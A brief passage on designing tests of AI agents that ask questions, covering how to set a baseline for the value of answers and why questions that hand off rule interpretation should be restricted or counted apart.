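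An agent that takes the right step after its question is answered might have taken that step anyway, so the measure needs a baseline. Suppose the agent takes the right step after 80% of the answers it gets. If it would have done so 75% of the time without them, the answers added only five percentage points. A test builder can find the baseline by rerunning the agent from the points where it asked and leaving the questions unanswered.

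If an agent asks whether a lamp is "of a kind used for cycles", whoever answers is applying the rule for the agent. A test of rule application should therefore allow only questions of fact, or count other questions separately.
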